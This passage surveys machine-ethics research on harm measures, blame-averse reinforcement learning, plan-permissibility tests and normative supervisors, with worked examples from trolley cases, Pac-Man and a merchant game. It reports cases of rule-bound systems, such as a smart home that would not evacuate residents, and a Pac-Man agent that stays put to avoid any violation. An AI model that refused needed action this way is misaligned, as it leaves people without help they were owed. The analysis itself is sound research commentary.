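The philosophical question of what to compare is also a practical one in precision medicine, which tailors treatment to the individual. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argue that doctors should consider how many patients a treatment would kill and how many it would save, not only the difference between the two numbers. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided" and defend standard decision theory, which uses only the outcomes that occur. The most serious objection comes from *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), which concludes that when the outcome is death, more people will generally die under the policy that the counterfactual approach selects.

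In an expanded version of their paper, Beckers and colleagues show that the two camps disagree about one number, $\lambda$, the extra weight given to harm. The standard rule, to treat if treatment raises average survival, is the objective of Richens and colleagues with no treatment as the default and $\lambda$ at zero. Mueller and Pearl's position amounts to a $\lambda$ above zero, which can lead to different decisions. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, likewise argue that the two kinds of analysis lead to equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings.

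Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil illustrate it with Russian roulette. One gun kills with probability 1/6 and another with probability 1/7. If the first is the default and the two outcomes are independent, then of every 42 people, switching to the safer gun saves 6 and kills 5 who would have lived. The benefit is larger than the harm, but an agent with $\lambda$ above 0.2 keeps the more dangerous gun.

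Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same numbers can support a sensible decision in another setting. Suppose cash bail would prevent the rearrest of 14% of arrestees but cause the rearrest of another 12%, who would otherwise have avoided it. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm that the state's own intervention causes. This defends harm aversion for some decisions, but designers still have to work out which ones.

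Sawant and Stensrud (2025) raise a different problem in *Counterfactual Harm*, using three invented options for latent tuberculosis. The results below are scored from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one patient in six, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 6 for one patient in six, 3 for the rest |

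Strong antibiotics leave at most half of patients worse off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at most half worse off than strong ones would. A clinic that switched whenever a new drug helped at least as many patients as it harmed could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would.

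The circle arises because this count ignores how much worse off each patient is, and because the baseline changes with every comparison. Using the same default for every comparison removes the circle, since $U-\lambda h$ then gives each option a single number. But all three options average 3.5, so an agent with any harm aversion would choose whichever one its designer had named as the default. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences are consistent by the usual axioms of rational choice, provided they are defined over everything that would happen under each action. Circles can appear when the ranking of two options depends on which other options are available. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, which cannot produce a circle, but they concede that a suitable choice of utilities can put the three options in any order.

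### Learning to avoid causing harm

*Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) describes an agent that learns to avoid being to blame for harm. In the paper's dilemma, the agent chooses a campsite in a dry forest. A safe site earns 10 points. An unsafe site is easier to reach and earns 20, but camping there sets the forest on fire, and a fire subtracts 100. If the agent camps safely, a pyromaniac will eventually burn the forest down anyway. The total is therefore −90 for camping safely and −80 for camping unsafely, so an ordinary agent learns to choose the unsafe site and burn down the forest.

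Comparing outcomes with a default does not help here, because the forest would have burned anyway. Herlau gives the agent a diagram of the possible causes of a fire and charges it for the fire only to the extent that it is to blame for an actual cause. The degree of blame for an event is

$$B = 1-\frac{\text{expected time until the event after the agent's action}}{\text{longest time for which the agent could have postponed it}}.$$

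If an action causes harm in 1 step that the agent could have delayed for 10 steps, the blame is 0.9. The agent learns these times by trial and error. It keeps track of the longest delay that was once possible, so behaving well after a catastrophic action does not clear it of blame.

Herlau trained 50 ordinary agents and 50 blame-averse ones, and tested each on 100 episodes. The ordinary agents averaged −80.0. The blame-averse agents averaged −90.0, which is the score for camping safely. They estimated their blame at 0.99 for an unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's fire. For an AI whose estimates can't be read directly, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses the AI's observed behaviour to derive bounds on how much harm it expects a decision to cause compared with a baseline.

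Herlau's result shows that the method works on one small problem for which a person had drawn the causal diagram. Blame is still only a penalty, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. Unsafe camping now scores about 20 − 99 = −79 against about 10 for safe camping, but if the unsafe site were worth 120 points, the agent would burn the forest again. The choice of causal theory also matters, although Herlau calls the practical differences minute. Herlau's version allows the analyst to imagine the case without the pyromaniac. The version that Beckers and colleagues use allows facts to be held fixed only at their actual values, so if both fires were lit, the two together would count as the cause and neither would alone.

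Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, return to comparing actions with a default, now for sequences of decisions. They define the harm rate as the probability that the chosen action turns out worse for the individual than a reference action. They subtract a penalty of $\beta$ times the harm rate from each outcome, then train on the adjusted outcomes with a standard algorithm. The harm rate depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the individual's outcomes under the two actions. They cannot determine $\rho$ from data, so they try several values.

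The method was tested on 60 months of records for 8,916 simulated HIV patients, with four drug combinations, one of which served as the reference. These are the results for $\rho=0$.

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment as recorded in the data | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| Trained without a harm penalty | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Trained with $\beta=3$ | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| Trained with $\beta=7$ | 5.095 | 0.065 |

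The strongest penalty cuts harm by three-quarters but lowers the outcome by 16%. Li and colleagues describe this as safer treatment "without compromising primary therapeutic effectiveness", which understates the loss. Their check on $\rho$ is also weaker than it looks, because they seem to have varied $\rho$ only in training. The policy trained without a penalty has a harm rate of 0.268 at every value of $\rho$, although the formula for harm depends on $\rho$.

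The harm rate has two limitations. It treats a trivial shortfall the same as a grave one, though Li and colleagues also offer a version that measures the size of the loss. It also compares outcomes only at the step where the agent acts, so it assigns no harm to a drug that helps this month but ruins the patient's chances next year. The ordinary part of the reward would still reflect the later damage, but without the extra weight meant for harm.

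Li and colleagues also suggest using an existing policy as the reference and searching for a safer one. If designers repeated this, making each new policy the next reference, they could end up back at an earlier policy, as in the tuberculosis clinic example. Keeping the original policy as a fixed reference would at least let them see how far the agent had drifted from it.

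## Testing whole plans for moral permissibility

A measure of harm gives an agent a score for each option, but someone still has to decide which scores are acceptable. Software from a group at the University of Freiburg in Germany instead classifies each option as permissible or impermissible, checking it against several ethical principles.

### A robot that knows several principles

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe a software library for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", which runs on a robot called IMMANUEL. They argue that an action that satisfies several principles is likely to be acceptable to more people, and that a robot whose principles conflict can hesitate and ask a human. Designers could also give different robots different moral outlooks. In a pilot study that Lindner summarises in *Felix Lindner Publications*, however,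 80 people watched a video of a robot facing a moral dilemma. Those who did not already know the dilemma tended to blame the robot more for the same act if it expressed uncertainty.

A designer using HERA lists the possible actions and their consequences, what causes what, how good or bad each item is, and what the agent intends. Lindner and colleagues apply three principles to three dilemmas. The utilitarian principle permits only the options with the highest total utility. The Pareto principle forbids an option only if another is better in some respect and worse in none. The doctrine of double effect can permit an act with bad effects if the agent neither intends them nor uses them as a means to the good ones.

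One dilemma is the ordinary trolley case. In another, an overloaded boat will sink and drown four people unless the crew throws the heaviest overboard. In the last, a care robot gets an elderly man to exercise by falsely telling him that it will end up in a junkyard if he doesn't.

| Principle | Turn the trolley | Throw the man overboard | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Required | Required | Required |
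| Pareto | Optional | Required | Optional |
| Double effect | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

(On double effect, the paper's text permits leaving the trolley alone and not lying, while its summary table says that the principle does not apply to inaction.)

The lie violates the doctrine of double effect because the man's false belief is the means to his health. Throwing the man overboard satisfies the doctrine because he would have drowned anyway, so by HERA's test the throw does not cause his death. By this test, killing a doomed person a moment early never causes a death. The same kind of test wrongly implies that Alice is not to blame for stealing golf clubs that Eve was about to steal.

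Under the Pareto principle, turning the trolley is optional, as some people believe, but for a weak reason. Each choice spares someone whom the other kills, so neither is better in every respect. The principle would also permit turning the trolley away from one person and towards five.

HERA can also learn which consequences are good. In one example, a robot must choose between baking a cake and killing three people, and does not know whether cakes and deaths are good or bad. It begins with four equally likely hypotheses: both are good, both are bad, only cakes are good, or only deaths are good. It assumes that people are four times as likely to praise something if it is good, and four times as likely to punish it if it is bad. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone punish a killing, it assigns these probabilities to each action being permissible.

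| Principle | Baking | Killing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 80% | 20% |
| Double effect | 80% | 20% |
| Pareto | 96% | 36% |

These numbers could rank the two actions, but they measure the robot's confidence, not how bad the actions are. If the robot became certain that cakes and deaths are both bad, double effect would give both actions a probability of zero, although the deaths have a utility of −3 and the cake −1. The robot learns only these values, so a person still has to supply the principles and the causal model.

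### Principles as tests on a plan

Robots usually carry out sequences of actions, and judging each action separately can mislead. A utilitarian robot that did so would refuse any step that makes things temporarily worse, even if the best final outcome requires it. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, therefore restate the principles as tests on a whole plan. The designer gives every action and fact a utility, which is negative for those that are morally bad. The value of an outcome is the total utility of the facts that hold at the end.

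- Deontology: no action in the plan is bad in itself.
- Utilitarianism: no reachable outcome has a higher value.
- Do no harm: every bad fact at the end would still hold whichever of the plan's actions the agent left out.
- The Asimovian principle, named after Isaac Asimov's law that a robot must neither cause harm nor allow it through inaction: no other plan would prevent any of the bad facts at the end.
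- Do no instrumental harm: no bad fact at the end is a means to one of the agent's goals. A fact is a means if the plan would miss the goal once that fact was deleted from the effects of some of its actions.

Double effect combines two of these tests with three further conditions. A plan passes if:

1. it passes the deontological test
2. at least one of its goals is good
3. none of its goals is bad
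4. it does no instrumental harm
5. the value of its outcome is above zero.

In the trolley case, the survival of the five people has a utility of 5 and their deaths −5, while the survival of the one person has a utility of 1 and his death −1. Pulling the lever is neutral in itself. In the footbridge version, the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing a big man off a bridge onto the track, and the push itself has a utility of −1. In both versions, the outcome of acting has a utility of 5 − 1 = 4, and the outcome of doing nothing has a utility of −4. Lindner and colleagues do not state some of the table's verdicts on doing nothing, but these follow from their definitions.

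| Test | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Utilitarianism | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Do no harm | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Asimovian | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Do no instrumental harm | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Double effect | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Deontology distinguishes pulling the lever from pushing the man only because the designers scored pushing as bad in itself, though they gave no such score to throwing a man into the sea. The test for instrumental harm appears to do better, since it distinguishes the two actions by what causes the five to survive. The five still survive if you delete the one man's death from the effects of pulling the lever, but the trolley hits them if you delete the big man's death from the effects of pushing him.

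That result depends on how the designers divided up the facts. Their model has a single fact for the big man being "dead on the track", so deleting his death also puts him back on the bridge. His body stops the trolley whether or not he dies, so if the model had separate facts for where he is and whether he is alive, his death would no longer count as a means, and the push would pass this test.

The last condition of double effect is also fragile, because it requires an outcome above zero rather than the best one available. Suppose there is a second side track with four people on it. Sending the trolley there is worth 5 − 4 + 1 = 2, so it passes, although using the other side track would kill only one person. The result also depends on where the designer sets zero. If the designer counts deaths as bad but survival as neutral, pulling the lever is worth −1 and fails, although it is still 4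 better than doing nothing.

All the outcome-based tests evaluate only a plan's final state. A plan that injures someone and heals them later can therefore pass the do-no-harm test. To forbid such plans, a designer can add a fact that becomes true when an injury occurs and stays true from then on.

### How hard the tests are to run

The deontological test needs only one pass through the plan. The do-no-harm test is much harder, because several actions together may be responsible for a harm. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a plan that switches on a lamp and lights a candle. Removing either action alone leaves the room lit, so a program must also try removing both. A plan with 22 actions has about 4.2 million combinations to try.

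The tests for doing no harm, doing no instrumental harm and double effect are co-NP-complete. One suitable combination is enough to prove that a plan fails, but no known method finds it efficiently in every case. The utilitarian and Asimovian tests are PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself. A program has to consider every other plan the agent could have followed, not just shortened versions of the plan being tested.

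Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, tried to generate harmless plans for a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing crates, in which the player can crush a cat or cause a crash by leaving a crate on a railway line. To steer the search away from bad plans, Benninger penalized each harm that would have been avoided by leaving out some of the plan's actions. In the hardest puzzle, an ordinary planner took a few thousandths of a second to find a five-step plan that kills the cat. The fastest of five moral planners took more than 12 minutes to find the harmless 22-step plan, and three had not finished after an hour.

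Benninger's penalty is a simple detriment measure and could rank plans that fail the test. The ranking would be crude because the penalty gives a cat's death the same weight as a train crash. Benninger uses the penalty only to guide the search, and the final test rejects any plan with avoidable harm, regardless of how many harms it contains.

### When every plan fails

In both trolley cases, the Asimovian test forbids every option, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer saving five people to saving one.

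The do-no-harm test never leaves an agent in this position. Doing nothing always passes, because leaving actions out of an empty plan changes nothing. But doing nothing passes whether the trolley threatens five people or five million. If the agent's task requires it to act, the test doesn't rank the harmful plans either, so injuring one person and killing ten fail equally.

Every option can fail the test even when there is no tragic dilemma. Dennis describes a smart home that would not evacuate its residents. Their safety has a utility of 10, but having the lights on and making people leave the house each have a utility of −1. If there is a fire at night, people need the lights to find their way out. When the home applies double effect to one action at a time, turning on the lights scores −1, so it leaves them off. Dennis allows the utilities to change with the context. If being able to see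 is worth 2, turning on the lights scores 1 and passes.

Judging the whole plan would not solve the problem without such a change. Turning on the lights and evacuating everyone is worth 10 − 1 − 1 = 8, but both steps are slightly bad and are means to safety. The Freiburg version of double effect therefore forbids the plan, although a ranking by total utility would choose it. The Freiburg version also forbids doing nothing, because the outcome is worth 0 and must be worth more than 0 to be permissible.

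### Explaining why plans fail

One way to help is to tell a person why each plan fails and let that person choose. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that answers questions of the form "why this rather than that?" The user suggests a change to the robot's plan and names a principle. The program looks for a plan that includes the change and satisfies the principle. If there isn't one, it drops the principle, finds a plan that includes the change, and explains what is wrong with that plan.

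Suppose a railway controller asks why the program recommends leaving the lever alone under the do-no-harm principle. The program reports that leaving it alone is permissible because doing so does not cause the five deaths, whereas pulling it is impermissible because that causes one death. For a longer plan, the program can list every bad action that the user would have to remove to make the plan permissible. The list lets the user distinguish an impermissible plan that contains a lie from one that contains a killing, but the user has to judge that killing is worse.

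The explanations can also be thin, only repeating the scores that the designer entered. In *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020), a care robot can either lie to an elderly man or beg him to exercise. The program explains that the plan to lie is impermissible because lying is bad, and that the plan to beg is permissible because begging is not bad.

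For the 2022 paper, Krarup and colleagues recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, excluding those who finished suspiciously fast or took very long. Each participant read the robot's verdict on the trolley case, with an explanation based on one of three principles, and then predicted its verdict on the footbridge case. People who read the utilitarian explanation were more likely to expect the robot to approve of pushing the man. Explanations that compared both options did not work significantly better than explanations of one option. The study suggests that people can infer a robot's principle from a sentence or two, but it did not test whether explanations help anyone choose between two bad plans.

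Users can also switch principles. The controller dislikes the do-no-harm answer, asks again under utilitarianism, learns that pulling the lever is permissible, and pulls it. Krarup and colleagues present this as a way to explore a plan until it meets the user's moral standards. Someone who had already decided what to do could use it equally well to find a principle that permits the decision.

### Ordering plans by the gravity of what they violate

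Dennis and colleagues build the missing order into the agent, as in the example of the aircraft without brakes. When two plans tie on their most serious violation, the agent compares how many violations each has at that level, then moves on to less serious ones. In another example from the same 2013 paper, the aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land.

| Landing site | Concerns violated (5 is the gravest) |
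|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The field with people is the worst option. The other two options tie at level 4, but landing near the power lines also risks a violation at level 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

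The agent uses this order only when its normal plans run out or fail. In a further example, another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent tries a right turn, as the rules of the air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The agent then asks a planner for alternatives and turns left, which breaks a rule of gravity 2. If the intruder matches that turn too, the two remaining plans, an emergency landing and a return to base, both risk a collision with an aircraft, which has gravity 4. The emergency landing would also break the low-flying rule and risk hitting something on the ground, so the agent returns to base.

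Dennis and colleagues verified this case by model checking, which searches every state a program can reach. They let the intruder appear or disappear at any point. For each concern, they proved that if the chosen plan violates it, every untried plan violates the same concern or one at least as grave. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds. Like Dennis and colleagues' 2016 proof, these proofs hold only relative to the agent's beliefs. The agent also relies on the planner to label each plan with the concerns it might violate.

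Such a proof shows that the agent follows its ranking, but not that the ranking is right. The smart home also followed its principle correctly. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that asking stakeholders for their values is not enough to guarantee that such a system is correct. Dennis suggests also checking that the system respects overriding safety and legal constraints and gives the right answer in specific test cases.

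Lindner and colleagues object that this ordering ranks plans by their ultimate consequences, regardless of whether an agent uses harm as a means. Pulling the lever and pushing the man both violate a ban on killing, so they would rank equally. A designer could list using killing as a means as a separate, graver concern, but the planner would then need something like the Freiburg test to detect it. The two approaches are compatible, since the tests can identify what is wrong with each plan and the ordering can compare the results.

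### Ranked values over time

In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022), Grandi, Lorini and colleagues extend lexicographic ordering to values that concern the whole course of a plan, such as "never do anything dangerous". They write the values in temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". This makes it possible to detect harm that heals before the plan ends, which the Freiburg tests miss. A moral conflict occurs when no plan satisfies all the agent's values, and the agent then has to decide which ones to give up.

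In one example, someone is blocking the path of a hospital robot that delivers blood. The robot can ask the person to move and then wait for them to do so, or it can sound a loud horn. Its top value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. It also has two goals, to reach its destination and to do so without delay.

| Value or goal | Ask and wait | Sound the horn |
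|---|---|---|
| Never dangerous | Satisfied | Satisfied, except near the operating theatre |
| Never annoying | Satisfied | Violated |
| Arrive | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Arrive without delay | Violated | Satisfied |

For a routine delivery, the robot's goals rank last, so it asks and waits. For an urgent one, a designer can rank the goals above the ban on annoying people, and the robot sounds the horn. Near the operating theatre, it asks and waits even if the delivery is urgent, because safety still ranks first. Grandi and colleagues call the position of the goals the agent's "degree of morality", and recommend limiting it so that a robot's goals can never override its safety values.

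Several values can share a priority level. One version of the ordering ranks one plan above another only if, at the first level where they differ, it satisfies every value the other does and at least one more. If each plan satisfies a value at that level that the other violates, the plans are incomparable. Another version counts the satisfied values at each level, which makes more plans comparable but treats all values on a level as equally important.

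Grandi and colleagues prove that two given plans can be compared in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Determining whether a moral conflict exists, or whether a better plan of limited length is available, is PSPACE-complete. A robot can therefore quickly identify the less bad of two plans it has already found, but it may be unable to establish that either is the lesser evil among all its options. The method also has trouble with values that a plan can satisfy to different degrees. It assumes a known environment in which each action's effect is certain, whereas an agent that learns by trial and error must choose among violations before it knows what its actions will do.

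## A norm supervisor that picks the lesser evil for a learning agent

An agent trained by reinforcement learning may break any norm that its reward leaves out. A group at TU Wien has worked on this problem since 2021. Its first solution leaves the trained agent unchanged and adds a separate program, the normative supervisor, which checks the agent's options before every move. The supervisor removes the forbidden options, or picks the least bad one if all of them are forbidden. Neufeld, Bartocci and two colleagues introduced it in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) and tested it more thoroughly in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022).

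### From a situation to a list of moves

Their test case is the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze eating food pellets while two ghosts wander at random. Touching a ghost normally loses the game, but after Pac-Man eats a "power pellet", the ghosts are scared for a while and he can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" version of the game forbids eating ghosts. This rule has little moral weight, but it is a clear norm that conflicts with a tempting reward.

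At each turn, the supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the available moves (north, south, east, west or stop). It translates these facts and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligation in which default rules, such as the ban on eating ghosts, can give way to stronger rules or exceptions.

The ban is on eating ghosts, but the agent only chooses moves, so the supervisor also needs "counts-as" rules. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and within reach of the cell to the north. Because a ghost's next move is unknown, the designers treat any move that could result in eating a ghost as a violation.

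The theorem prover SPINdle then works out which moves the norms forbid. The supervisor removes those moves, and the agent's policy picks the remaining move with the highest expected reward.

The logic is useful when norms conflict directly. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a driver who must not exceed the speed limit but ought to speed when taking a dying child to hospital. If the designer ranks the second rule above the first, the prover derives an obligation to speed, and the supervisor records no violation.

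### Scoring moves when all are forbidden

Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared ghost close by on each side. Every move, including standing still, could result in eating one of them. The supervisor then gives each move a score:

$$\text{score} = \text{norms applied} - \text{norms defeated}.$$

To score a move, the supervisor assumes that the move is obligatory and runs the prover again. A norm that forbids the move conflicts with this assumption and counts as defeated. A norm that requires the move counts as applied, and norms that the situation doesn't trigger count as neither. The supervisor passes the highest-scoring move to the agent. If several moves tie, it passes them all and the policy chooses among them. The designers took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicts between commands in the Vedas and preferred the norm that conflicts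 with the fewest others.

Neufeld and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a game position where Pac-Man can go east, go west or stop, and all three actions violate the ban. They then add a second norm that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must be standing still. The scores for these two norms alone are as follows.

| Move | Ban only | Ban and second norm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
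| East | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| West | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

With the ban alone, the moves tie and the policy picks the most profitable one. Adding the second norm makes the supervisor recommend only stopping. Stopping is still a violation, and the supervisor logs it as one.

Oddly, the formula lets fulfilled norms offset violated ones. A move that violates two norms and fulfils three scores 1, while a move that violates one norm and fulfils none scores −1, so the supervisor would recommend the move with more violations. The group's later measure counts only violations.

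### Pac-Man under supervision

For the 2022 tests, the researchers trained an agent on 250 games without norms, then had it play 1,000 games under each set of norms. The maze had 97 food pellets.

| Norms enforced by the supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79 (all orange) |
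| Eat no ghosts or power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and stay out of the regions around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The ban on eating ghosts cut the number eaten by about 98% without affecting how often Pac-Man won. The score fell because ghosts are worth points. Neufeld and colleagues prove that a vegan Pac-Man can be forced into a violation only when he is between two scared ghosts or in a dead end with one scared ghost at the exit. Nearly all the recorded violations happened when he was between two ghosts.

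The last row is unsurprising because the forbidden regions contain food that Pac-Man must eat to win. In the row above it, Pac-Man lost six games out of seven, even though it doesn't need the banned power pellets to win. One reason is that the ban created four more places where a ghost could trap it. The other is that the policy didn't account for the ban. It kept recommending the cell with the power pellet, the supervisor kept blocking that move, and the next-best move was sometimes to stop, so Pac-Man could stay stuck until a ghost caught it.

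In another version, the first violation cancelled the ban for the rest of the game. Pac-Man committed 55 violations in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. The researchers say this violation rate is significantly higher than under the permanent ban, and suggest that the points from later ghosts had drawn Pac-Man into positions where it had to eat one. But the difference could be due to chance, since Pac-Man committed 43 violations under the permanent ban. Still, an agent that profits from what follows a violation has a reason to end up in dilemmas.

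### Teaching the agent with a fixed penalty

A supervisor that only blocks moves cannot teach the agent to plan ahead. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car that learns it may not enter a private road only when it gets there. The car has to turn back, although it could have taken a legal route from the start. If the road leading there is one-way, the car can't turn back legally.

The 2022 Pac-Man paper suggested that the lesser-evil module could help an agent learn ethical behaviour, because it measures the "moral worth (or rather, detriment)" of actions. However, Neufeld's first attempt to teach an agent ethical behaviour used only the supervisor's yes-or-no verdict, not its score.

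The method is called norm-guided reinforcement learning. During training, the supervisor judges every move, and the agent receives a penalty

$$R_N(s,a)=\begin{cases}-p & \text{if the norms forbid } a \text{ in state } s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For each move, the agent learns $Q_x$, the total reward it can expect from the game, and $Q_N$, the total penalty it can expect. Neufeld tried two ways of combining these estimates. In the lexicographic version, the agent keeps only the moves with the best $Q_N$ and chooses among those by $Q_x$. In the weighted version, it maximises $Q_x + wQ_N$ for some weight $w$.

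The first test used a tiny maze with one ghost and 11 food pellets. The ban on eating the ghost was indirect. Pac-Man had to be benevolent, eating a person was not benevolent, and the blue ghost counted as a person. After 9,000 training games, the two versions played identically.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
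| Ordinary training, with supervisor | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm-guided training | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Norm-guided training, with supervisor | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor stopped the ordinary agent from eating ghosts but made it play much worse. Norm-guided training alone kept the score up, though the agent still ate a ghost about once in seven games. Combining the two gave the best results on every measure, except that the agent accidentally ate one ghost in 1,000 games.

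### When the size of the penalty does not matter

Neufeld proves that a policy that is best at avoiding penalties for one value of $p$ is best for every other value. Every violation carries the same penalty, $p$, so a policy's expected total penalty is $p$ times its expected number of violating moves, with later moves discounted. Doubling $p$ doubles this total for every policy and leaves their order unchanged. Designers therefore do not have to decide how severely to punish an agent, provided that three conditions hold.

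The first is that all violations carry the same penalty. If the penalty for lying doubles and the penalty for stealing stays the same, the order of the policies can change.

The agent must also compare penalties before rewards, because a large enough reward outweighs any penalty added to it. The weighted version has this problem, since doubling $p$ has the same effect as doubling $w$. Neufeld relies on an earlier proof by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that some $w$ is large enough if an ethical policy exists, but the designer still has to find that $w$.

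Finally, the theorem is about the best possible policies, and a trained agent may not have found one. In the tiny maze, the supervisor prevented nearly all the violations that remained after training, so the agent could have avoided them but had not learned to.

The lexicographic version did worse in the full-sized maze, where the agent had to estimate $Q_x$ and $Q_N$ from a few features of each position. Pac-Man stayed at its starting point, where it could not break any norm. The weighted version won 91.9% of its games and ate 0.034 ghosts per game. When Neufeld allowed it to eat blue ghosts, it didn't use the permission, because its features recorded how many ghosts were near but not their colour. With separate features for the two colours, it ate 0.81 blue ghosts and 0.02 orange ones per game.

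### Duties that arise after a breach

A yes-or-no penalty fails with contrary-to-duty obligations, such as the duty to kill gently if one kills. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, demonstrates this failure in a game where a merchant collects wood and ore on the way to market and bandits attack in dangerous areas. The merchant can fight them off, hand over its goods, or try to escape.

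A "pacifist" merchant has two norms. It must stay out of dangerous areas, and if bandits attack it in one, it must negotiate by handing over its goods. The merchant has to pass through one dangerous area on the map, so it cannot avoid breaking the first norm.

| Response to the attack | Yes-or-no penalty | Norms violated |
|---|---|---|
| Fight and keep the goods | −1 | 2 |
| Hand over the goods | −1 | 1 |

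The merchant violates a norm whichever response it chooses, and breaking a second norm adds no penalty. Both responses therefore receive the same penalty, and the merchant learns to fight because fighting earns more reward.

Neufeld's answer is violation counting. The agent now chooses in three stages:

1. It keeps the moves with the best $Q_N$, the expected total of yes-or-no penalties.
2. Among those, it keeps the moves that violate the fewest norms at this step.
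3. Among those, it picks the move with the highest expected reward.

The merchant now hands over its goods in the first dangerous area and goes around the second. Neufeld also tried a map with four dangerous areas, where avoiding the second would force the merchant through two more. There, the merchant entered the second area, committing one avoidable violation to prevent two later ones. The original supervisor could not have recommended this, because it looks only one move ahead.

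Counting violations required a new definition of a violation. The earlier software recognised one only if it could prove that a specific move was forbidden, which caused problems when a duty could be fulfilled in several ways. If the merchant could negotiate either by handing over its goods or by singing, the earlier translation would make both obligatory, and since the merchant can do only one thing at a time, each duty would forbid the other action. Under the new definition, a violation occurs whenever the prover can show that something is obligatory but cannot show that it is the case. Either handing over the goods or singing then fulfils the duty.

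Neufeld also found a way to avoid running the prover at every step. A program calculates the number of violations for every combination of relevant facts and actions in advance, and the agent looks up the numbers in a table. This cut training time by more than 99%, but the table doubles in size with each additional fact.

The first of the three stages counts the steps at which the agent violates any norm, and the number of norms violated matters only in the second. An agent would therefore rather violate ten norms in one step than one norm in each of two consecutive steps, which the merchant game does not show. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations ten and eleven steps ahead add up to 0.35 + 0.31 = 0.66, so the agent would also prefer them to a single violation now, which counts as 1.

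### Grave and trivial breaches

The main objection to counting is that it treats all norms as equally important. It would send the aircraft without brakes straight towards the manned one. The count also depends on how the designer divides up the norms. Suppose a car can avoid a pedestrian only by swerving across a solid line onto the verge. If the designer replaces "do not leave the lane" with separate rules about the line and the verge, swerving counts as two violations instead of one, and hitting the pedestrian becomes the lesser evil.

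The logic can rank one norm above another, but the ranking takes effect only when two norms directly contradict each other, as in the case of the dying child. A ban on hitting people does not contradict a ban on crossing lines, so ranking them has no effect. The designer could add an exception that permits crossing a line to avoid a collision, but would then need a similar exception for every other combination of norms that might clash in practice.

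Neufeld acknowledges the gap and suggests weighted violations as a possible extension, for dilemmas in which an agent cannot fulfil both a more important norm and a less important one. Neufeld did not use graded penalties from the start because someone would have to find weights that produce the desired behaviour, and the effects of a given set of weights are hard to predict in a complex environment. The fixed penalty had removed this problem.

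### A separate penalty for each norm

The group accepted that drawback in its next method, which Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan describe in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024). In *Star Wars*, a restraining bolt is a device that makes robots obey. Other researchers had already used the name for a technique that gives an agent extra reward for satisfying a formula in temporal logic. The Vienna group's version, the normative restraining bolt, penalises violations instead. A designer specifies when each norm is violated and attaches a penalty. A small automaton for each norm tracks the agent's actions and triggers the penalty when a violation occurs.

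Rewarding compliance backfires because an agent complies with a conditional norm whenever the condition is absent. A merchant that must not cut wood from trees complies at every step it spends away from trees, so it can collect reward by dawdling. Neufeld and colleagues work through an example on a small map, with a discount factor of 0.9, in which no reward for compliance works. The reward must exceed about 103 points per step to stop the merchant from cutting the wood, but stay below about 60 to stop it from lingering in a dangerous area instead of going to market.

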